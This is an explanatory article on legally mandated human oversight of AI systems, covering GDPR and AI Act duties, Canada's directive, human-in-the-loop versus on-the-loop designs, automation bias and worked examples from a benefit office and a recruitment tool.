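# Mandatory human oversight of AI systems: what laws and policies require, and whether it works

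## What does it mean to require human oversight of an AI system?

Mandatory human oversight is a requirement, in law or binding policy, that people be able to understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does. Such requirements now appear in data protection law, government rules for official decisions, and general AI statutes such as the European Union's AI Act of 2024. They use similar wording for quite different obligations. One rule governs how a company designs its software, another governs whom an office assigns to oversee the system, and another applies only when someone contests a decision.

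The example of a public office that pays a benefit shows how much these obligations differ. Applicants send in details of their income, rent and household. Software that the office bought from a company processes each application and recommends granting or refusing the benefit, and an official sees the recommendation before the office sends a letter. This is an ordinary arrangement, and the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists this use of software among those that the country's federal rules cover.

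In the AI Act's terms, the company is the provider, which develops an AI system or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The office is the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The person the office assigns to check or supervise the software is the overseer, also called a reviewer if they check individual applications. An override is the overseer's decision to reject or change the software's recommendation.

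### Five forms of the duty

A single legal system could impose all of the following on the benefit office and its supplier at once.

| Form | Who owes it | To whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | The office | The applicant | At the moment of decision |
| Duty to build the system so that people can oversee it | The provider | The office, and through it the applicants | During design, with effect for as long as the system is in use |
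| Duty to assign qualified staff | The office | The applicants, with a regulator to enforce it | Throughout the period of use |
| Rule that a person takes the final decision | The office | The applicant | In every case, before the outcome is final |
| Right to human review | The office | The applicant who asks for it | After the decision |

The best-known ban on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision is solely automated if an organisation takes it without meaningful human involvement. The ban therefore applies to a benefits office whose software sends out refusals by itself, because a refusal settles whether the applicant is entitled to money and so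 has legal effects. It no longer applies if an official really weighs the software's recommendation. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats an example from the EU's official guidelines in which a person reviews an automated recommendation and takes account of other factors, so the final decision is not solely automated.

One of the ban's exceptions lets a national law authorise the automation if that law also protects the applicant. The ban also might not apply to favourable decisions. In *Minding the machine*, a study of the GDPR rule's forerunner, Bygrave (2000) thought it extremely doubtful that the older rule covered decisions with purely beneficial effects. If the GDPR rule is read the same way, the office could automate its grants and send only the refusals to officials.

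Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. High-risk systems carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban, and they include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. For the benefit office, this means an official must be able to understand the software well enough to interpret its recommendations, and be able to disregard them or stop the system. The official does not have to look at each application. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal study of oversight law, notes that the article requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. A provider could therefore comply in full even if officials at the office using its system never override a recommendation.

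Article 26 of the same Act deals with part of that problem by requiring the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether this split between provider and deployer fits what psychologists know about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. The provider controls the causes that come from the system's design, while the deployer controls those that come from motivation, organisation and setting. For example, a well-designed screen does little to reduce automation bias in an official who has two minutes for each file.

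Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a person to make the final decision in some cases. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes the version then in force: where a federal decision is likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact, there must be specific points of human intervention during the process, "and the final decision must be made by a human". The department assesses the level of impact beforehand and publishes the assessment. Responsibility rests with the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone else whom the head of the department names (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024).

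Unlike the GDPR's ban, the Canadian rules also cover partial automation, so they apply even when an officer decides alone after reading a machine-made score or summary. But whether a human must make the final decision depends on the stakes, and a department could let software decide on a minor benefit. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, similarly recommends formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and lighter arrangements elsewhere, in a checklist on human intervention.

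A right to human review lets an applicant ask a person to inspect a decision that has already been made and consider changing it. It usually accompanies a ban on full automation, as a safeguard for cases in which the law still permits it, and twelve of the policy documents in Green's survey grant it explicitly. Green objects that this puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, many of whom do not know about the right or lack the means to use it. A remedy can also be slow, so someone who cannot pay their rent in the meantime may lose their flat even if they win the review.

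### Three aims

Lawmakers have had three aims for these duties, which they often mention together. The most obvious is to catch errors. The software may misread an income statement or be unable to account for a household that fits none of its categories, and an official reviewing the file can correct this. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, oversight should similarly aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The GDPR's preamble also refers to correcting inaccuracies and minimising the risk of errors.

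Another aim is to treat people with respect. When the European Commission first proposed an EU-wide rule on automated decisions in 1990, it cited people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and warned of institutions that decide solely on a person's "data shadow". Bygrave thought that merely being judged by a machine could, in some circumstances, insult a person's dignity seriously enough to trigger legal protection. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) examines dignity as a source of these rules. If the argument holds, an applicant refused by software with no human involved has grounds for complaint even if the refusal was correct.

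The remaining aim is to make a person answerable for the decision. The Commission worried that an official would give a computer's result too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. If a named official is responsible for the refusal, the applicant or a court can ask that official for reasons.

One arrangement can serve one of these aims and fail another. An official who signs two hundred refusals in an afternoon without opening a file is rubber-stamping, that is, approving outputs without examining them. The letters carry a name, so on paper somebody is answerable. But the official has caught no errors and has given no applicant any thought. (Rubber-stamping and automation bias can occur separately. One official reads the whole file and still trusts the recommendation too much; another has no faith in the software at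 all and signs because the queue is long.)

Suppose the office drops the signatures and instead has an analyst watch the weekly figures, with power to halt the software. If refusals of single parents suddenly double, the analyst may spot a fault that no reviewer of individual files would have noticed, but this doesn't give applicants a hearing. Or the office might have a caseworker interview every applicant for half an hour and then require the caseworker to follow the software's recommendation. Applicants would probably feel better treated, but every wrong recommendation would still take effect.

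Answerability can also fall on the wrong person. Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for a faulty algorithm onto the low-level staff who operate it. The benefit official would then take the blame for software that someone else chose and that the official could not properly examine.

How to judge an oversight requirement therefore depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to catch mistakes, evidence that reviewers miss most of a system's mistakes would leave little justification for the requirement. That evidence would matter much less if the aim is to give the applicant a hearing. If the aim is to make someone answerable, the important facts would be who has the authority to change the outcome and who gets the blame.

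### Where the duties come from

Two lines of work lie behind the modern rules, one in engineering and one in data protection law, and both have a landmark from 1978. In engineering, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control underwater vehicles remotely, with particular attention to human supervision of partly autonomous machines. Research of this kind divides supervision into several tasks, which a text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists as planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. In the benefit office, the provider does most of the planning and programming, leaving the official to monitor, diagnose and intervene.

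*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why those things are hard to do well. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about process plants such as chemical works, where automatic controls run the plant and an operator takes over when something goes wrong. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may handle an emergency like a beginner. Bainbridge also cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

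A plant's owners install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. The operator cannot follow a fast computer's decisions step by step and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor has "an impossible task" if the owners brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough. A benefit office could face a similar problem if it buys software because its officials decide inconsistently and then relies on those officials to catch the software's mistakes. The AI Act shows the influence of this kind of research. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*).

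Legal limits on automated decisions start with the French data protection act of 6 January 1978. *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a study of the GDPR's rule and its predecessors, gives the original French text. Under the act, no court decision that involved assessing human behaviour could rest on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions could use such processing, but not as their sole basis. The act also gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning in automated processing whose results were used against them.

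Only a few countries had rules limiting fully automated decisions before the EU took up the idea. The Commission's proposals of 1990 and 1992 led to Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 24 October 1995, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of things like their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Explaining its 1992 draft, the Commission wrote that "human judgement must have its place", and gave the example of an employer who rejects a job-seeker purely on the result of a computerised psychological test. Member states could implement the directive in different ways. Italy's 2003 code prohibited such decisions by courts and administrative bodies, but gave people only a qualified right to object to those made by private companies.

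On 27 April 2016, the EU adopted the GDPR, which replaced the directive, and two narrower laws. One prohibits police and criminal justice authorities from making solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The other, on airline passenger records, requires someone to review each automated match individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities act on it.

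Since then the duties have spread beyond Europe. Green gathered 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or passed laws. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven ask for human input that is "meaningful". Laws or bills in countries including Argentina, Mauritius and Kenya followed the GDPR in restricting solely automated decisions by default, while those in Brazil and Uganda allowed such decisions and gave the people affected certain protections. Canada's directive took effect on 1 April 2019, with compliance due a year later. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that requires meaningful human review when government bodies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions.

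Oversight rules that legislatures have passed are not always in force, though, and benefit offices are a good example. In 2024 New York's legislature passed a bill that allowed state agencies to use automated systems in delivering public assistance only under "continued and operational meaningful human review", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. But the section with the same number in the state's code, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Disclosure of automated employment decision-making tools* (2026), only requires agencies to publish a list of their automated employment tools. In the EU, the amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). As of December 2026, European benefit offices and their suppliers are not yet bound by the duties to build systems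 for oversight and to assign qualified staff, but the GDPR's older rule on solely automated decisions does apply.

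## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

In a human-in-the-loop design, no output of an AI system takes effect until a person acts on it. In a human-on-the-loop design, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. The main difference is what happens when the person does nothing. If an official overseeing benefit letters falls ill at noon and nobody takes over, the afternoon's letters wait in a queue under the first design, but under the second they are sent, including any that are wrong.

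Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop systems can look almost the same on a screen. The first shows a recommendation and an "approve" button, while the second shows a recommendation, a countdown and a "stop" button. They are also adjacent on the ten-level scale of automation that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that this scale has only one dimension, so more automation on it always means less human control. But a benefit office could automate the arithmetic on every file and still leave its officials free to change any result.

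### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that moving from level five to level six changes the person's role as well as how much control they have. They define a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and as on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it.

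Under these definitions, an official who checks a letter, finds nothing wrong and lets it go is in the loop if the letter needs the official's sign-off, however routine the signature. If the letter would go out anyway, the official is on the loop, and the review is still useful because the official would stop a faulty letter. The definitions apply to one decision at a time, so a single machine can combine both designs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route around traffic. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route.

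Their more controversial claim is that only the on-the-loop role involves human oversight. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor a process and intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. Someone who has to click for the process to continue is part of that process, and can be in the loop without overseeing anything, for example by clicking "approve" every time without using any judgement.

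The point about clicking is hard to dispute, as the official who signs two hundred unopened refusals shows. The claim that overseeing is always a separate role from being a necessary link is less secure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Baum and Laux co-wrote, illustrates real-time oversight with a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report on a patient. If the hospital cannot release the report without the radiologist's signature, the radiologist is a necessary link and also catches the mistake. Baum and Laux can reply that the radiologist holds two roles, signing as part of the process and checking as an overseer. The claim then holds, but it doesn't help the hospital determine whether this particular radiologist is overseeing the system. For that, the hospital would have to check whether the radiologist has the time, information and authority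 to correct reports, and uses them, just as it would for somebody on the loop.

Baum and Laux also suggest that well-run on-the-loop oversight may protect people better than a perfunctory sign-off. This is probably true, but it compares an attentive person with an inattentive one. An official who approves every file without reading it lets through the same errors as a monitor who never opens the dashboard. If both pay attention, the official has the advantage of seeing every file.

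Official usage differs too. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists a human in the loop as one way to achieve oversight, but adds that intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the AI Act's own terms, so the two usages don't conflict, but nobody should use their definition to interpret a statute. Their work still gives lawmakers a good reason not to treat a person's presence at the point of decision as proof that anyone checked the decision. It also gives employers a reason to separate running a process from overseeing it where they can, since people who run a process may lack the distance to judge it.

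### In command, and out of the loop

The Commission's list has a third entry, human-in-command. This is the ability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when, how and whether to use it. In the benefit office, this would be the director, who might allow the software to handle housing supplements but not disability claims, and switch it off in the week that the eligibility rules change. The director need not see any applications. A system can therefore have a human in command whether it has an official in the loop, a monitor on the loop, or neither.

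Baum and Laux describe something close to this, which they call anticipatory oversight. A person sets limits before the system runs and revises them after seeing the results. For example, a car's emergency braking system acts too fast for the driver to correct it in the moment, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

With a human out of the loop, the system decides and nobody can intervene. That can be reasonable. PDPC's *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's data protection regulator, gives the example of software that recommends products to customers. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it. The guide bases the level of human involvement on how severe and how probable the harm is.

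The labels are not standard. In the Singapore guide, "human-over-the-loop" means a user who supervises and can take over, as a driver does with GPS navigation. Most writers call this on the loop. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "over the loop" means setting objectives and reviewing overall performance, which is closer to being in command. Checking what a system does by default is safer than trusting the label.

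The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a circuit in which sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point to a drawing by Sheridan and colleagues that extends such a circuit to run through a human supervisor. "On the loop" spread through military writing. The US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, predicted that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring how machines carried out certain decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) then sorted robotic weapons into in-, on- and out-of-the-loop types. In machine learning, a "human in the loop" may just be someone who labels training examples. Wilson and colleagues object that a decision system such as the benefit office's has no loop, because the outcome does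 not normally flow back to where the information came from. They think the phrase mainly reassures people without describing what the human does.

### The intervention window

Someone on the loop can only help during the intervention window, the time after a problem becomes visible and before it is too late to prevent its effect. *Losing Humanity* describes an extreme case, an American gun system called C-RAM that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The military writer Peter Singer reported that its operator has half a second to override it, and that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Human Rights Watch classes weapons with very limited supervision as effectively out of the loop, even if a human can technically veto their actions.

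In an office, the window for intervening is longer but can still be too short. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists four things that determine whether an operator can intervene in time: how quickly the system has a significant effect, how observable it is, how much attention people give it, and how easily they can correct a failure. Suppose the benefit software wrongly stops a payment on Tuesday and the money is due on Thursday. Two days may be plenty of time to fix the mistake, but an analyst who looks at the figures only on Mondays won't see it until after the payment was due.

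An in-the-loop design, in which nothing happens until the person acts, avoids the problem only if waiting is harmless. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, sends a recommended response to an operator who must decide almost at once whether to fire. The operator is in the loop, but if they hesitate, the rocket lands. Waiting six weeks for a signature on a correct decision may also harm an applicant.

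Reviewing decisions after they have taken effect can improve only later decisions. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months, overseeing an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and give feedback on the assistant's behaviour. They found the work repetitive and remained unsure whether their feedback made any difference. They had reason to doubt it, since the lecturer wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first and the team used it to update the system only once. Eight tutors on one course cannot show how common the problem is. Still, new filters and a way to share cases with colleagues made the work more stimulating and sociable but did not remove the uncertainty, which suggests that a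 better interface cannot replace actual influence over the system.

### What each design asks of its staff

| Design | Intervention window | Staffing | Attention | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Open until the person acts, but delay may do harm | Grows with the number of decisions | Repeated judgement on similar cases | Rubber-stamping |
| On the loop | Set by how fast the system's effects become final | Can stay small as volume grows | Long, quiet monitoring with sudden demands | Noticing too late, or not at all |
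| In command | Weeks or months, for the system as a whole | A few senior people | Occasional review of overall results | Harm to individuals goes unseen for a long time |
| Out of the loop | None | None for oversight | None | Errors continue until someone outside complains |

People fail differently in these two roles. A person in the loop with too much to review approves more and reads less. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue" among people who must keep clicking to let a software agent continue. A person on the loop has too little to do, which is the problem Bainbridge warned about in operators who watch a screen where almost nothing happens. Baum and Laux add that moving someone from in the loop to on the loop may make their work harder, because they must stay alert without the engagement that comes from taking part.

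An example shows the difference in staffing. Suppose the office receives 2,000 applications a day and the software decides 4% of them, or 80, wrongly. Each review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers notice 70% of the wrong decisions they examine. The office could put a person in the loop for every file, or let the software decide and have people check a random 5% afterwards.

| | Review every file | Check a random 5% |
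|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 2,000 | 100 |
| Staff time per day | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| Wrong decisions among those files | 80 | 4 on average |
| Errors caught | 56 | About 3 |
| Errors that stand | 24 | About 77 |

Reviewing every file would take fifty people, each working through 40 files in eight hours without a break. Even then, 24 wrong decisions would get through every day, assuming reviewers check the last file as carefully as the first. The random check needs only two or three people, but it takes just as much staff time for each error caught, a little over seven hours, so it is no more efficient at correcting wrong decisions about individual applicants.

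Its advantage is that it can reveal a fault in the software. If an update raised the error rate from 4% to 12%, the checkers would find about eight errors a day in their sample instead of about three. At the old error rate, they would find eight or more on fewer than one day in a hundred, so a supervisor who sees that number has good reason to stop the system. After the update, the checkers would have roughly a 60% chance of finding at least eight errors on the first day and a 94% chance of doing so at least once within three days. Each day sooner that the supervisor stops the system saves another 160 people from a wrong decision.

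Full review would produce twenty times as much evidence, but someone would have to collect it. Each of the fifty reviewers would go from finding about one error a day to finding about three, which is easy to put down to a bad batch. Correcting a letter does not repair the software that wrote it, so each day the reviewers would correct 168 of the 240 wrong decisions and let 72 through while the software kept running. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) likewise treats interventions as temporary, with the automated process taking over again once one ends.

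A random sample can also miss faults that affect few people. If the software wrongly refuses every foster carer, and 20 of them apply each day, on average only one will appear among the 100 files, so the total number of errors will hardly change. A checker might still spot the pattern by recording the type of each mistake, or the office could sample more files from small groups. The sums also leave out the correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change, and there will be more of these as reviewers handle more files.

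### Choosing a design, and mixing them

On-the-loop oversight suits decisions that are frequent, fast and easy to reverse. High volume makes it expensive to review every decision, but it also makes patterns of error show up quickly. If the office can pay the missing money a few days later, the errors that get through in the meantime do limited damage. This depends on someone correcting them, including those in older cases, and on applicants being able to manage until then.

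In-the-loop review is the better choice for decisions that are rare, slow and hard to undo, such as a demand that a family repay several years of benefits. A few hours of an official's time is a small burden compared with the damage from a mistake, and the family loses nothing by waiting. Neither design suits decisions that are both fast and irreversible, among which those about weapons have the highest stakes. People can control such decisions more usefully in advance, by setting limits for the system or choosing not to automate.

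Most organisations make several kinds of decision, so they mix the designs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends approving a system over the loop, monitoring it on the loop, and putting a person in the loop for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. In the benefit office, suppose 500 of the 2,000 daily decisions are refusals, and these contain 50 of the 80 errors. Officials could review every refusal before it goes out, since a mistake there leaves someone without money, and check a random 5% of the grants. They would spend 115 hours and catch about 36 errors, which is less than a third of the time of full review and almost two-thirds of the errors it catches.

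Hospitals can divide oversight by rank as well as by case. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a wrong reading for one patient, a clinical safety officer watches for trends across many patients, and a governance committee limits the AI tool to certain patient groups. Baum and Laux favour such layers when a front-line worker has to both approve individual decisions and oversee the system, because someone further away can provide the independence that the worker lacks.

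Designs also change over time. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners, including one from the energy industry who wants people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. Others expect the same path. The plan is sensible if the early reviewers really check the decisions, but the override rate can mislead. If 4% of the software's decisions are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, they override 2.8% of its decisions. If they tire and catch only 20%, the override rate falls to 0.8%. The software would appear to have improved, and the office might take this as proof that it no longer needs people in the loop. To find out whether it had improved, the office would need someone else to recheck a sample of the files that the reviewers had approved.

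## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

The EU's AI Act divides the work of enabling effective human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, under Article 14, and the deployer, under Article 26. For most of these systems, the Act does not specify whether a human must be in the loop or on the loop.

For example, suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that reads CVs, scores applicants against the job description and gives a recruiter a shortlist. The software company is the provider, the chain is the deployer and the recruiter is the overseer. The tool is high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

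A hiring tool can remain high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance looks at how much a system actually influences employment decisions. The Act does exempt Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as some that only check an assessment a person has already completed. Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system even if its maker meant it only as support. The exemption would rarely cover tools that score applicants, since it excludes systems that profile people.

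### What the provider must make possible

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amending regulation, changed when Article 14 applies but not its wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the five-paragraph text as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

Paragraph 1 contains the basic design duty, which applies to the period when the system is in use. The recruiter must be able to oversee the tool while it screens the applicants, so thorough testing before the sale is not enough.

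Paragraph 2 directs oversight especially at the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from intended use. For example, a provider can easily foresee that a busy recruiter will never open the CVs left off the shortlist.

Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it could build a screen that shows what lowered each applicant's score, or write in the instructions that a recruiter must read a random tenth of the rejected CVs. The instruction would take the provider almost no work but would take the chain many hours to follow.

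Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Ability | Example with the recruitment tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the tool reads scanned CVs badly, and notices when it scores them all near zero |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and on-screen reminders warn the recruiter that a high score is easy to believe |
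| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 measures similarity to the job description, and is not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone whom the tool ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can halt the screening without losing applications or setting off automatic rejections |

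Providers may struggle to give overseers the abilities that depend on understanding the system. Many recruitment tools now run on a general-purpose model from another company, and the provider of the finished tool must still meet the high-risk requirements. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through these requirements with staff from an Italian bank. They warn that the provider may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. This makes meaningful oversight harder for the employer too, because the provider can't tell recruiters about limitations it doesn't know.

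### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 contains Article 14's only requirement for a human in the loop. It covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

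The word "separately" is important. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always agrees, the pair misses 30%, the same as one reviewer. Independent checking also rejects more true matches, because either reviewer can block a match. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they reject almost 10%.

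The rule requiring a second check does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. The rest of Article 14 still applies. When police use such a system on recorded material, Article 26 also forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

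### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. For the supermarket chain, this means recruiters who know what the job involves, have learned how the tool tends to fail and can put a low-ranked applicant back on the list. They must also have support, which would include enough time to read CVs. The Act does not define any of these four terms, and it sets no minimum hours of training or maximum number of applications per recruiter. Recruiters can also have the authority to override the tool but be discouraged from using it. If they have to justify every override in writing but can accept a rejection with one click, most of them will soon learn that accepting is easier.

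The chain must also follow the provider's instructions for using the tool. If the provider instructs it to read a tenth of the rejected CVs, the chain would be legally required to do so, though it could still decide how to organise its staff for this.

| | Software company (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Designs the interface, chooses the oversight measures and writes the instructions | |
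| Before first use | Supplies the tool in a form that gives overseers the five abilities | Assigns and trains recruiters; tells affected workers and their representatives |
| During use | Collects information on how the tool performs | Monitors the tool, tells applicants about it, ensures that the data it feeds in are relevant and keeps logs for at least six months |
| If a risk appears | Corrects the tool or withdraws it | Suspends use and informs the provider and the authority |

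The last duty is a form of human-in-command oversight because it concerns the whole system. If the chain has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool, not just correct a few shortlists.

An employer can also become a provider, under rules reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If the chain used an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, it could be giving a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. It would then have to meet the design duties of Article 14 as well as the duties of Article 26.

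### What "effective" leaves open

Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no threshold for effectiveness. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 100 suitable applicants a year at each of two companies. Recruiters might override 70 of those rejections at one company and 5 at the other. Article 14 does not make clear whether 5 is enough. Providers must document the accuracy they expect of the tool, but Article 14 requires no accuracy figure for the tool and the recruiters together.

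*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that a checklist taken from Article 14 may not reduce risks effectively. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) list seven checks for human oversight. All seven are process controls, such as confirming that someone can take over, and none tests how well people oversee the system.

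The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" is also open to argument. A small provider could say that explaining each score would be disproportionate for a tool used to fill weekend jobs. An applicant might answer that the recruiter cannot correctly interpret a score without an explanation. Both arguments fit the wording, so a supervisory authority or a court will have to decide between them.

The clause on automation bias is even weaker. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness does not remove it. A recruiter can read the warning and forget it, or remember it and still trust the score.

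### Who is responsible for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that this clause is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and the drafting history does not explain why lawmakers included only this bias and not others, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a system too much.

The clause also gives the duty only to the provider, which has less control over the problem than the employer. The employer controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable.

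Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider's easiest response, adding a notice that users may over-rely on the tool, isn't sufficient. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they think providers must assess whether their measures work. They also argue that deployers have a similar duty, since what counts as "necessary" training and support under Article 26 should depend on the problems that Article 14 identifies. Their reading is attractive because it places responsibility on those who cause the over-reliance. But Article 26 never mentions automation bias, and an employer could fairly reply that lawmakers would have written the duty there if they had wanted to impose it on deployers.

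Enforcing the duty would be difficult under either reading. Suppose a rejected applicant complains that the recruiter just followed the tool. A single decision rarely proves this, because a careful recruiter might have agreed with the tool too. Showing a bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment, and an experiment that recreates the recruiter's work would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the instructions and the time stamps. A log showing that someone confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes would be strong evidence. But the Act requires the employer to keep the log for only six months, so unless another law requires longer, it may be gone before the case begins.

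It may also be unclear whether the tool was wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier research on oversight, a provider states that its tool selects applicants from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on fixed statistics. With so few applicants, selecting just one more woman would also make the rates equal. Unless someone can establish that the shortlist was unfair, it is impossible to show that automation bias led the recruiter to accept an unfair one.

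The clause could even encourage recruiters to override correct outputs. To show that it takes automation bias seriously, a provider might design its tool to make recruiters doubt it. Suppose the tool judges 500 applications and gets 40 wrong, and the new design raises the share of errors that recruiters catch from 50% to 70%. They correct 28 errors instead of 20. But if the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change rises from 2% to 6%, they spoil about 28 correct results instead of 9. The design then causes about ten more mistakes than it prevents, and some suitable applicants may be rejected as a result. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have accepted such errors in order to keep humans in charge of decisions.

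They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all relevant biases, and bind both providers and deployers. They looked to standards because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act soon. Lawmakers did amend it a year later, but left this clause as it was.

Complying with both articles would also not settle whether a rejection was a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier read the EU's top court as saying that this depends on how decisive the tool's output was.

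### When the duties apply, and the fines

Neither article applies yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027, and that the obligations have not changed. According to the Omnibus, the deadlines were delayed because technical standards and some of the national authorities that will enforce the Act were not ready on time. The new dates are fixed, so further delays to the standards would not postpone them.

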